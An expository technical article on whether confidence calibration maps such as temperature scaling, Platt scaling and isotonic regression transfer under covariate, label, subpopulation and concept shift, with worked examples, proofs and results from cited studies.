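# How the type of distribution shift determines whether a confidence calibration map transfers

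## What it means for a calibration map to transfer

Machine learning models often give each prediction a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely it is to be right. A spam filter might score a message at 0.95 for spam, and a language model might score its own answer to a trivia question at 0.8. A model is *calibrated* if, among all the predictions it scores at 0.8, about 80% are right, and likewise for other scores. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where anyone can check how often it rained on the days a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. Modern neural networks tend to be poorly calibrated, usually because their scores are too high. A common fix is to leave the model unchanged and fit a small function, called a *calibration map*, that converts the raw score into a better probability.

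Fitting the map takes labelled cases, meaning cases where someone already knows the right answer. The distribution that supplies these cases is the *source*, and the one on which the map is then used is the *target*. For example, a hospital might fit the map on last year's patients and use it this winter, or a company might fit it on maths questions and then let customers ask about contracts. What changed between source and target determines whether the map still works, can be corrected without any target labels, or can be corrected only with new labels.

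### Scores, outcomes and maps

Let $X$ be the input, $S$ the confidence score the model gives before any recalibration, and $Y$ the outcome that the score is meant to predict: 1 if the answer is correct (or the case belongs to the class in question) and 0 if not. A calibration map $g$ turns $S$ into a probability $g(S)$. On a distribution $D$, that probability is calibrated when

$$P_D(Y=1 \mid g(S)=p) = p$$

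for every value $p$ that $g(S)$ takes.

The subscript $D$ matters because calibration depends on the data. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) defines calibration relative to a particular set of cases and, in the limit, to the population behind them, so "this model is well calibrated" is incomplete unless it specifies the cases or population. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) makes the same point about language models that grade other models' answers, describing calibration as local to a distribution rather than an intrinsic property of the grader.

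Calibration also differs from accuracy. If a calibrated classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and we predict "yes", the prediction still has a 40% chance of being wrong. A forecaster who assigns every case the overall share of correct answers is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which answers are more likely to be correct.

Three maps turn up again and again. Two of them work on the log-odds of the score, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, whose inverse is the logistic function $\sigma$. *Temperature scaling* has one parameter:

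$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right), \qquad T > 0.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards the middle. With $T=2$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75. But 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever $T$ is, so temperature scaling can't help a model that is right only 30% of the time when its score is 0.5. *Platt scaling* adds a second parameter that slides everything up or down:

$$g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big).$$

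For both, one usually picks the parameters that minimise log loss on the labelled source data, log loss being the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the map gave to what actually happened. *Isotonic regression* drops the formula for the curve and asks only that it never go down. Given labelled pairs $(s_i, y_i)$, it solves

$$\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}}\ \sum_i \big(y_i - g(s_i)\big)^2 .$$

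The result is a step function that can follow any increasing shape, but it needs more data and assigns the same probability to all scores on a step.

All three maps use only the score, so they assign the same probability to any two inputs with the same score, however different the inputs are. This limitation causes most calibration failures under distribution shift.

### Measuring calibration, and why ranking is no evidence of it

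The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. To see what it measures, define the *reliability function* $r_D(s) = P_D(Y=1 \mid S=s)$, the true share of outcome 1 among cases with score $s$. Since $Y - r_D(S)$ averages to zero at every score, the cross term vanishes when one expands the square, and the Brier score splits in two:

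$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(g(S)-Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[(g(S)-r_D(S))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_D\big[r_D(S)(1-r_D(S))\big].$$

The second term does not depend on $g$, only on how informative the score is about the outcome. The first term is zero exactly when $g$ equals $r_D$. So the reliability function is the ideal calibration map for its distribution, and the first term is the loss added by using any other map.

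*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, $\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,|P_D(Y=1 \mid g(S)) - g(S)|\,\big]$. With finite data one sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ the share of them with outcome 1 and $\bar{p}_b$ their mean stated probability. ECE is easy to read, and slippery. Its value depends on where one puts the bin edges, and with few cases it can be badly biased. It also gives the useless constant forecaster a perfect score of zero, where the Brier score would charge that forecaster 0.25 if half the answers are correct. Afrin and Shihab rank their methods by Brier score and log loss for this reason and keep ECE as a secondary check.

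The third measure, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is about something else. Draw one case with outcome 1 and one with outcome 0, independently, and call their scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S^+ = S^-).$$

The AUROC is 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one and 0.5 when the scores are noise. Recalibrating with a strictly increasing map $g$ doesn't change the AUROC on any distribution. $g(S^+) > g(S^-)$ holds exactly when $S^+ > S^-$ does, and ties stay ties, so both probabilities in the formula are unchanged.

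Good ranking on the target therefore doesn't show that the map is calibrated there. For example, a map might assign a confidence of 0.6 to half the cases and 0.9 to the other half. If 60% and 90% of those cases are correct on the source, the map is perfectly calibrated there, with an AUROC of 0.70. If only 10% and 40% are correct on the target, the stated probabilities are 0.5 too high in both groups, but the AUROC is still 0.70.

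The same separation appears in real scores. In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, eight small open models graded answers on eight kinds of task. Averaged over 448 source-target pairs, temperature scaling fitted on the source lowered ECE on the target from 0.393 to 0.281 and left AUROC at 0.611, as the proof implies. The exceptions in their data come from maps that are not properly increasing. Isotonic regression creates ties on its flat steps. About a fifth of the Platt fits, each made on only 24 labelled items, had a slope below 0.01, which is so flat that it almost eliminated the ranking.

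### Four ways for the target to differ

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which parts of the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ change between source and target.

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ |
| Label shift | the proportions of the outcomes, $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ |
| Subpopulation shift | the shares of known or hidden groups | the distribution of $X$ and $Y$ within each group |
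| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$, in a way that no change in outcome proportions or group shares accounts for | nothing in general; many authors add $P(X)$ |

In 2017 Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters, and long tweets became common without any change in what makes a tweet positive or negative. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, use this as an example of covariate shift, though they also allow the share of positive tweets to change for unrelated reasons. Label shift occurs when a pandemic multiplies the cases of viral pneumonia but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Subpopulation shift occurs when a hospital's patients come from two clinics and one of them doubles its referrals. Concept shift occurs when the same input has a new outcome, as when a reader loses interest in a topic and documents that used to count as relevant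 no longer do.

The taxonomy goes back to Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009). Storkey lists covariate shift, prior probability shift (the older name for label shift) and several others, of which source component shift is the closest to subpopulation shift. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) formally defined the main types and added concept shift, which they noted was missing from the 2009 book. Their definitions also specify causal direction. Covariate shift occurs only where the inputs determine the outcome, as a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, and prior probability shift only where the outcome produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms.

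The terms for distribution shift were used inconsistently when Moreno-Torres and colleagues began their work, and still are to some extent. They found one earlier paper that defined covariate shift as a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, which everyone else holds fixed. "Concept shift" is the least consistently used of the four terms. Some researchers have used it, or "concept drift", for any difference between training and test data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use it to mean that $P(Y \mid X)$ changes while $P(X)$ stays the same or, in problems where the outcome produces the inputs, that $P(X \mid Y)$ changes while $P(Y)$ stays the same. González and colleagues require both conditional distributions to change, and allow $P(Y)$ to change as well. Readers therefore have to check which definition a paper uses.

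The last row of the table includes a proviso because label shift also changes $P(Y \mid X)$. If pneumonia becomes ten times as common, an ambiguous X-ray is more likely to show pneumonia, even though the disease looks the same. Defining concept shift as any change in $P(Y \mid X)$ would therefore include label shift, which can be corrected without target labels, whereas concept shift in general can't.

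### The identity behind transfer

The calibration map works on scores, while the four definitions are about inputs. A short identity connects them. Suppose the score is a fixed function of the input, so that knowing $X$ means knowing $S$. (If the model draws random numbers on the way to its score, count them as part of $X$.) Average $Y$ over the cases with score $s$, and do it in two steps, first within each input and then across inputs:

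$$r_D(s) = \mathbb{E}_D[Y \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\,\mathbb{E}_D[Y \mid X]\,\big|\,S=s\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_D\big[\,P_D(Y=1 \mid X)\,\big|\,S=s\,\big].$$

For text, where the possible inputs are separate strings that one could in principle list, this is a plain weighted average:

$$r_D(s) = \sum_{x:\,S(x)=s} P_D(X=x \mid S=s)\; P_D(Y=1 \mid X=x).$$

In *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Tasche (2022) discusses an equation of this form for any summary of the inputs. A confidence score is one such summary, and it reduces each input to a single number.

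With plenty of source data and a flexible enough family of functions, the fitted map $g$ is close to $r_{\text{source}}$. It transfers when $r_{\text{target}}(s) = r_{\text{source}}(s)$ at every score $s$ that occurs on the target. Target scores that never occurred on the source are a particular risk, because the map is extrapolating there. The split of the Brier score shows that using $r_{\text{source}}$ on the target adds $\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(r_{\text{source}}(S) - r_{\text{target}}(S))^2\big]$ to the best Brier score that any map could reach there.

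A real map seldom equals $r_{\text{source}}$ exactly. A temperature map has only one parameter and will be somewhat off at most scores, so its error on the target combines its misfit on the source with any change in the true rates between source and target. The condition is also slightly stricter than calibration requires. If an isotonic map gives 0.7 to two equally common scores whose true rates on the target are 0.6 and 0.8, the errors cancel and the 0.7 is calibrated. A strictly increasing map gives every score a different output, so its errors can't cancel this way.

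The weighted average has two ingredients, and either can change. Suppose that a language model gives 0.8 to its answers on two sorts of question, arithmetic and case law. At that score it is right on 90% of the arithmetic and 50% of the case law. On the source three quarters of the answers scored 0.8 are arithmetic, so

$$r_{\text{source}}(0.8) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.8,$$

and the raw score needs no correction at all. Now the model moves to a law firm, where the proportions are reversed. Nothing about any single question has changed, yet $r_{\text{target}}(0.8) = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Alternatively, keep the original proportions and let a new statute overturn most of the old answers, so that the model is right on only 10% of the case law. Then $r_{\text{target}}(0.8) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. In the first story the mix of inputs sharing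 a score changed; in the second it was $P(Y \mid X)$.

Covariate shift can change only the mix of inputs, and the calibration map still transfers if the score is *sufficient*, meaning that it contains all the information the input has about the outcome. Label shift generally changes both the mix and $P(Y \mid X)$, but the old and new outcome proportions are enough to correct for it. Subpopulation shift changes the mix, and also changes $P(Y \mid X)$ when one can't tell from the input which group a case belongs to. Concept shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$ directly, and without further assumptions no amount of unlabelled target data can guarantee a repair.

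### What X and Y are for a language model

For a medical classifier, $X$ is the scan and $Y$ is the disease. For a language model, the confidence score applies to a particular answer, so $X$ has to include that answer and the whole prompt, and $Y$ is whether the answer is correct. Afrin and Shihab's models grade answers against a reference, so they include the reference in $X$ as well. Their confidence score is a number the model writes when asked how likely the answer is to be correct.

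With this choice, "label shift" for a language model means a change in how often the model is right, not in how often the correct option on a multiple-choice test is C. Strict label shift also requires the correct answers to have the same distribution on the target as on the source, and the wrong answers likewise. This condition is hard to meet when the questions themselves are new.

If a question has one right answer and the grading is reliable, the prompt and answer together determine whether $Y$ is 1 or 0, even if no one knows which. $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ is then always 0 or 1, and $r(s)$ is the share of correct answers among those with score $s$. Almost every change of task is covariate shift by definition here, because new questions change $P(X)$ but not which answers to the old questions are correct. This does not guarantee that the calibration map transfers, because the score could be sufficient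 only if it separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, in which case the model would not need a calibration map.

A new version of the model is a separate problem because it changes the function that produces $S$. The old map receives scores it was never fitted to, even if users keep asking the same questions.

### One change, several names

The name of a shift depends on which variables one records. In the law firm example, an engineer who logs the full text of prompts and answers sees covariate shift. One who logs the topic of each question sees subpopulation shift, because the share of case law has risen from a quarter to three quarters. One who logs only scores and outcomes sees concept shift, because the relation between $S$ and $Y$ has changed, and a score of 0.8 that used to mean 80% now means 60%. All three descriptions are correct. $r_{\text{target}}$ is the same function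 in each case, and the damage to the map is the same, but the logs allow different corrections.

Tasche shows that label shift in $X$ carries over to any summary of $X$, including the confidence score, but covariate shift does so only if the summary is sufficient or the particular target distribution happens to allow it. His worked example has a single numerical input, with covariate shift between source and target, and reduces that input to a yes/no answer about whether it exceeds a threshold. If covariate shift still held after this reduction, the yes/no answers would be enough to recover the proportion of positives on the target, but the estimate they give is wrong.

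A shift can also be both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues describe two classes whose inputs never overlap. If the class proportions change, $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed, as label shift requires, and $P(Y \mid X)$ also stays fixed, as covariate shift requires, because each input belongs to one class with certainty. They remove the overlap between the two definitions by requiring that $P(X \mid Y)$ change under covariate shift. In their other example, ecologists who count plankton from photographs often group species into broad classes. When one species in a class blooms, the mix of images in that class changes, which changes $P(X \mid Y)$. If the ecologists had labelled each species separately, the same bloom would have been label shift.

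For language models, whether a shift is called concept shift or covariate shift most often depends on whether the standard of correctness is part of the input $X$. In one of the tasks that Afrin and Shihab use, a summary counts as correct outright if its word overlap with a reference summary reaches 0.30. Raising that threshold makes some correct summaries wrong, even though their text is unchanged. This is concept shift if the threshold is not part of the input, but covariate shift if the prompt states it. The same applies to today's date in a question about who holds some office.

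## Covariate shift, where only the inputs change

A calibration map can fail under covariate shift even though the model is as likely to be right on each input as before. The map estimates $P(Y=1 \mid S)$, and covariate shift only guarantees that $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ is unchanged.

Two inputs are enough to show the difference. Suppose that a model gives the score 0.7 to input A, on which it is right with probability 0.9, and also to input B, on which it is right with probability 0.5. On the source A and B are equally common, so

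$$r_{\text{source}}(0.7) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7,$$

and a score of 0.7 needs no correction. On the target there are three Bs for every A:

$$r_{\text{target}}(0.7) = 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

The model's accuracy on A and on B hasn't changed, but a confidence of 0.7 is now ten points too high. Other mixes of A and B could put the true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Monitoring the scores wouldn't help, because A and B have the same score and a histogram of the model's confidence can look exactly as it did before.

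Covariate shift changes the weights in the average for $r(s)$, so $P(Y=1 \mid S)$ can change even though $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ stays fixed. Tasche traces the mistaken intuition that both stay fixed to the tower property, the rule of probability behind that average, which holds on both the source and the target.

### Scores that survive every covariate shift

If the score is sufficient, the model is equally likely to be correct on all inputs that share a score, so changing the mix of inputs doesn't affect the calibration map. Tasche proved that the score must be sufficient for the map to work on every possible target.

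The theorem covers all target distributions that meet two conditions:

- $P_{\text{target}}(Y=1 \mid X) = P_{\text{source}}(Y=1 \mid X)$, which is covariate shift.
- Any set of inputs that has probability zero on the source also has probability zero on the target, so the target's support lies inside the source's.

Then $r_{\text{target}} = r_{\text{source}}$ for every such target if and only if

$$P_{\text{source}}(Y=1 \mid X) = P_{\text{source}}(Y=1 \mid S)$$

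with probability 1 on the source.

For one half of the proof, suppose the score is sufficient. Then every input with score $s$ has the same probability of a correct prediction, $r_{\text{source}}(s)$. Since $r_{\text{target}}(s)$ is a weighted average of these equal probabilities, $r_{\text{target}}(s) = r_{\text{source}}(s)$ whatever the weights are. The support condition is needed because sufficiency on the source doesn't constrain inputs that never occur there.

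For the other half, suppose that the map transfers to every target of this kind. Pick any set $H$ of inputs that has positive probability on the source, and build a target by throwing away every source case whose input is outside $H$. Throwing cases away by input doesn't change $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ for the inputs that remain, so this is covariate shift, and its support lies inside the source's. By assumption the true rate at each score is still $r_{\text{source}}(S)$. Writing $P_H$ and $\mathbb{E}_H$ for the new target,

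$$P_{\text{source}}(Y=1,\, X \in H) = P_{\text{source}}(X \in H)\, P_H(Y=1) = P_{\text{source}}(X \in H)\, \mathbb{E}_H[r_{\text{source}}(S)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[\mathbf{1}\{X \in H\}\, r_{\text{source}}(S)\big].$$

This works for any set of inputs $H$, so $r_{\text{source}}(S)$ gives the right total probability of $Y=1$ on every set. That is the defining property of $P_{\text{source}}(Y=1 \mid X)$, so the two are equal and the score is sufficient. In the two-input example, if $H$ contains only input B, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 50% probability that $Y=1$ on the target.

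Tasche's example of a numerical input cut at a threshold shows how large the error can be. On the source 30% of cases are positive. Among positives $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean 1.5, among negatives one with mean 0, and both have standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) = \sigma(1.5x - 1.97).$$

The target has the same curve, but its inputs follow a single normal distribution with mean 2.5 and the same overall variance as the source inputs. Large values of $X$ are therefore much more common in the target than in the source.

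A yes/no version of $X$ records only whether it exceeds 1.5. On the source, 76% of the cases above this cut and 19% of those below it are positive. On the target, the figures are 87% and 35%, because the target's cases tend to have higher values of $X$ on both sides of the cut, and positives are more common at higher values. Applying the source's two rates to the target gives an estimate of about 64% positive, when the true share is about 76%. Tasche plots this estimate for a range of cuts, and it differs from the true share at all of them.

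The score $\sigma(X)$, a different summary of the same input, avoids this problem. It is a poor probability, since at $X=0$ it is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.12, but it is sufficient because $X$ can be recovered from it. Platt scaling with $a=1.5$ and $b=-1.97$ turns it into exactly $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, and that map is correct on the source and on every target with the same curve. A score's map can therefore transfer perfectly even if the score is badly calibrated, and calibration on the source, as with the 0.7 above, doesn't guarantee that the map will transfer.

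A sufficient score can discard some of the input. Johansson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that a representation preserves covariate shift in general only if it is invertible, and Tasche's theorem relaxes this condition. For example, the score can discard a question's typeface if the typeface has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

Even so, the scores of real models are unlikely to be sufficient. If a model's score is always 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, it can be sufficient only if $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ takes at most three values over all the inputs the model will receive. Tasche similarly argues that a yes/no summary of the inputs cannot be sufficient if they include a continuous quantity that helps predict the outcome.

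### Scores that survive one particular shift

Most people who deploy a model need the map to work on one target, not on all of them, and for a single target the requirement is weaker. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, state it as follows. Under covariate shift, $r_{\text{target}}(s) = r_{\text{source}}(s)$ if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[P(Y=1 \mid X) \,\big|\, S=s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[P(Y=1 \mid X) \,\big|\, S=s\big].$$

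They call this the expectation consistency condition. The proof is short because the reliability function is defined as a weighted average, which makes the left side $r_{\text{source}}(s)$ and the right side $r_{\text{target}}(s)$. The two input distributions can be far apart and still satisfy the condition, as long as predictions with the same score are equally likely to be correct on average under both.

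Their example has a single input $X$, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and has mean $-0.5$ on the source and $0.5$ on the target. The score is $S = 1 - 0.25X^2$ and the true probability is $P(Y=1 \mid X) = 1 - 0.5|X|$ (both formulas make sense only for $X$ between $-2$ and $2$). The inputs $X=-1$ and $X=1$ both have a score of 0.75. The first is more common on the source and the second on the target, but both have a true probability of 0.5, so their proportions don't affect the calibration error at that score. The same holds at every other score, so the shift leaves the calibration error at each score unchanged.

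The raw score in this example is wrong on both distributions, since a score of 0.75 corresponds to a true probability of 50%. The correct map, $g(s) = 1 - \sqrt{1-s}$, transfers to this target and to any other inside the source's support, because inputs with the same score always have the same true probability. The score is therefore sufficient, and Tasche's theorem already covers this case.

Dong and colleagues add that there are endless such examples, including every case where the score curve or the probability curve is symmetric about zero. As worded, this claim is too broad. Suppose the score is still symmetric, but the true probability is 0.3 at $X=-1$ and 0.7 at $X=1$. On the source, inputs at $-1$ are about 2.7 times as common as inputs at $1$, so a score of 0.75 corresponds to a true probability of 41%. On the target the ratio is reversed, and the same score corresponds to 59%.

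A map can transfer even when the score is not sufficient. Suppose a third input, C, also has the score 0.7, and the model is right on it with probability 0.7. If A, B and C are equally common on the source and the target has only C, the true rate is 0.7 on both, so the map is still correct. It would fail on a target made up of A alone. The map also stays correct under a shift that changes how common each score is but not the mix of inputs within a score, because the true rate at each score stays the same. For example, users might ask twice as many questions that score 0.7, and the old map would still be right if A and B stayed equally common among them.

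Dong and colleagues' expectation consistency condition holds for every target inside the source's support exactly when the score is sufficient. When the score is not sufficient, the condition identifies the targets to which the map still transfers.

The condition is hard to check because it involves the average of $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ over target inputs, which are unlabelled. A trustworthy estimate of $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ could replace the labels, but anyone who had one could report it directly as the confidence and wouldn't need the map.

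### Finding the target map without target labels

When a calibration map doesn't transfer under covariate shift, we can still find the correct one by combining labelled source data with unlabelled target data in one algebraic step. The source data show how often the model is right on each input, and the target data show how common each input is after the shift.

Let $\ell(g(S), Y)$ be the loss used to fit the map, such as log loss or squared error, and let the importance weight of an input be

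$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(X=x)}{P_{\text{source}}(X=x)}.$$

For inputs that one can list, the loss on the target is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(g(S),Y)] = \sum_x P_{\text{target}}(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \ell(g(S(x)),y).$$

Covariate shift is what allows $P(y \mid x)$ to appear without a subscript. Now replace $P_{\text{target}}(x)$ by $w(x)\,P_{\text{source}}(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(g(S),Y)] = \sum_x P_{\text{source}}(x)\, w(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, \ell(g(S(x)),y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,\ell(g(S),Y)].$$

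The right-hand side needs no target labels. For continuous inputs, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. The equation is valid only if $P_{\text{source}}(x) > 0$ wherever $P_{\text{target}}(x) > 0$.

If the map can take any value at each score, minimising the weighted log loss or squared error gives

$$g(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\,Y \mid S=s]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X) \mid S=s]} = r_{\text{target}}(s).$$

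In the two-input example, A falls from half of the cases to a quarter, so its weight is 0.5, while B rises to three quarters, so its weight is 1.5. The weighted rate at score 0.7 is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, which matches the true rate after the shift.

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (Pampari and Ermon, 2020) applies this identity to a general calibration loss, so one can add weights to Platt scaling, temperature scaling or isotonic regression. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) applies it to squared error and assumes that the weights are bounded.

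The identity is about whole distributions, and a calibration set is finite. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, worked out what one can promise from $n$ labelled source cases without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. They sort the scores into $B$ bins that each hold about the same number of source cases, and give every score in bin $b$ the weighted share of positives:

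$$\hat{\pi}_b = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} w(X_i)\,Y_i}{\sum_{i \in b} w(X_i)}.$$

Suppose that one knows the weights exactly and that they lie between two positive numbers, $0 < L \le w(x) \le U$. Then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the estimate in every bin at once differs from the true target rate for that bin by at most

$$c\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^2 \sqrt{\frac{B \ln(6B/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $c$ is a universal constant and $n$ has to be at least $c\,(U/L)^2 B \ln^2(6B/\alpha)$. The bound shrinks to zero as labelled data accumulate. If one has to estimate the weights, and the estimates converge to the true weights uniformly over all inputs, the map is still calibrated in the limit. If the weights are unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved, Gupta and colleagues call the problem "hopeless".

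The shift multiplies the error bound by $(U/L)^2$. If the weights range from 0.5 to 1.5, this factor is 9. Because the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, returning it to its no-shift value would take 81 times as much data. This is a worst-case bound, and actual errors may be much smaller. The bound also requires $L$ to be above zero, which rules out a target that lacks some of the source's inputs. The identity does not need this condition.

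Gupta and colleagues use bins because they proved that no method that gives every score a different output, as Platt and temperature scaling do, can have this kind of guarantee, even when source and target are the same. Those methods can still work well, but they rely on the true reliability function having roughly the shape they assume.

### What breaks the weights

Missing support is the most serious failure, because no weighting can correct it. Suppose a fifth of the target's answers with score 0.7 are to an input D that never occurs on the source, and the rest are to A and B in the ratio one to three, with a combined accuracy of 0.6. If the model is right on D with probability $q$, the true rate is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2q$, which could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68. Narrowing that range requires a target label or an assumption that D resembles something on the source, so collecting more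 source labels or unlabelled target inputs won't help.

Using the wrong weights can be worse than using none. Swapping the two weights in the example, so that A has 1.5 and B has 0.5, gives a weighted rate of 0.8, which is twenty points too high, compared with ten for the unweighted map.

Even correct weights can be too uneven to use. If 990 of 1,000 labelled source cases have weight 0.1 and the other ten have weight 90.1, the average weight is 1, as it should be, but those ten cases carry 90% of the total. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, is then about 12, meaning the sample is roughly as informative as 12 equally weighted cases. A few lucky or unlucky answers among the ten heavily weighted cases can therefore change the map substantially.

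In practice one has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and $d(x)$ is its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the source, then $w(x) = (1-d(x))/d(x)$. On images or text, the classifier can often separate the two easily, which makes the weights extreme. Pampari and Ermon, as well as Park and colleagues, therefore compute the weights from features inside a neural network, in some cases features trained to make source and target hard to tell apart.

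Weighting on features makes the weights less extreme, but it is exact only if $P(Y=1 \mid \text{features})$ is the same on source and target. By Tasche's theorem, this is certain only when the features are sufficient. If the features don't distinguish A from B, both get the same weight, and the weighted rate at 0.7 stays at 0.7. If the features have the same distribution on source and target, every weight is 1 and weighting changes nothing. The confidence score doesn't distinguish A from B either, so weights computed from the score alone can never correct the estimate of the true rate at a given score. Pampari and Ermon acknowledge that weighting on features reduces the bias without removing it.

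### When weighting has nothing to correct

If the score is sufficient and the map is flexible enough to match the reliability function, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same function, so weighting only adds noise. Pampari and Ermon similarly note that the classifier itself would be calibrated on both source and target if it could learn the true relationship between inputs and outcomes.

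A flexible map isn't enough if the score isn't sufficient. In the two-input example, the map can take any value at 0.7, but weighting still changes the answer from 0.7 to 0.6 because no function of the score can separate A from B.

A sufficient score also needs a calibration method flexible enough to fit the true rates. Suppose a sufficient score takes two values, 0.6 and 0.9, whose true rates are 0.55 and 0.9. Isotonic regression can match both, so it gives the same map however common each score is. Temperature scaling can't match both, because 0.9 needs a temperature of 1, while 0.6 needs a temperature of about 2, which would lower 0.9 to 0.75. If most source cases score 0.9 and most target cases score 0.6, the unweighted fit favours accuracy at 0.9, where few target cases lie. Weighting helps here by shifting the fit towards accuracy at 0.6, even though the reliability function is the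 same in source and target.

### What the experiments found

Pampari and Ermon's 2020 synthetic experiment showed early on that covariate shift alone can spoil a calibration map. They drew source and target inputs from two Gaussians with different covariances and used the same $P(Y=1 \mid X)$ for both. They trained a small neural network on a limited source sample, so that it would learn the relationship imperfectly, and recalibrated it on the source with isotonic regression. Between 70% and 80% of source points with a recalibrated probability between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive, but nearly all target points in that range were. Across the whole target, the network was worse calibrated after recalibration on source data than before it. When they refitted the map with the true importance weights, the result was close to what target labels would have given.

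The true weights are the catch, since only someone who built the data can know them. Pampari and Ermon also tested weighting on pairs of image classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with known weights to which they added increasing amounts of noise. With enough noise the weighted map did worse than no recalibration. (These datasets differ in the proportions of the two classes, so they are examples of label shift as well.)

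Results with estimated weights were mixed. Office-Home contains pictures of household and office objects in four styles, which give twelve source-target pairs. Weighting lowered the ECE of Platt scaling in eleven pairs and tied in the other, but it helped temperature scaling in six and hurt it in six. Park and colleagues saw large swings in both directions with handwritten and photographed digits. Adding weights to temperature scaling cut the ECE from 36.9% to 7.7% when the source was USPS (digits from US mail) and the target was MNIST (another handwritten set). When the source was MNIST and the target was SVHN (photographed house numbers), it raised the ECE from 10.3% to 25.5%. Most MNIST images had weights near zero in that case, so the map depended on the few that remained. This is roughly what we would expect from the support condition, since handwriting on a plain background barely overlaps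 with photographs of houses.

Dong and colleagues try to make the expectation consistency condition hold without using weights. They add a second output to the network and train it on source labels to estimate $P(Y \mid X)$. They then sort source and target inputs into bins by confidence, compare the average source and target estimates within each bin, and add the difference to the training loss. Training adjusts the scores until source and target inputs with the same score have the same expected accuracy. Their method, ECL, retrains the classifier, so it is not a calibration map in the usual sense.

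They tested it on digits, on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object) and on ImageNet photographs against sketches. For digits and PACS, they used one domain as the target and combined the rest as the source. The table shows the target ECE in per cent for the model's confidence in its top answer, averaged over ten runs. TransCal is a method based on importance weights.

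| Target and network | No recalibration | Temperature scaling on source | TransCal | ECL | Using target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| PACS photographs, ResNet50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 22.2 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 32.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Temperature scaling fitted on the source barely helped in any of these rows, and weighting made a clear difference only on the ImageNet sketches. ECL did much better than both, but its lead over the best of the other methods was smaller. On SVHN with the same network, a method based on distributionally robust learning reached 23.7%. PseudoCal, which blends target images to make artificial labelled data, reached 15.7% on the sketches and slightly beat ECL on USPS with one network (5.0% against 5.3%). Across all the networks in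 this comparison, ECL changed accuracy by between $-1.5$ and $+2.1$ percentage points.

The gap to the last column suggests that ECL only partly achieves its target condition. It estimates $P(Y \mid X)$ from source labels, so it extrapolates on a sketch or house number unlike anything in the source, and the training loss can't be used to check whether the extrapolation is right. The tables for the real datasets give calibration error and accuracy but no Brier score or AUROC, so it is hard to know how well the new scores still separate right answers from wrong ones.

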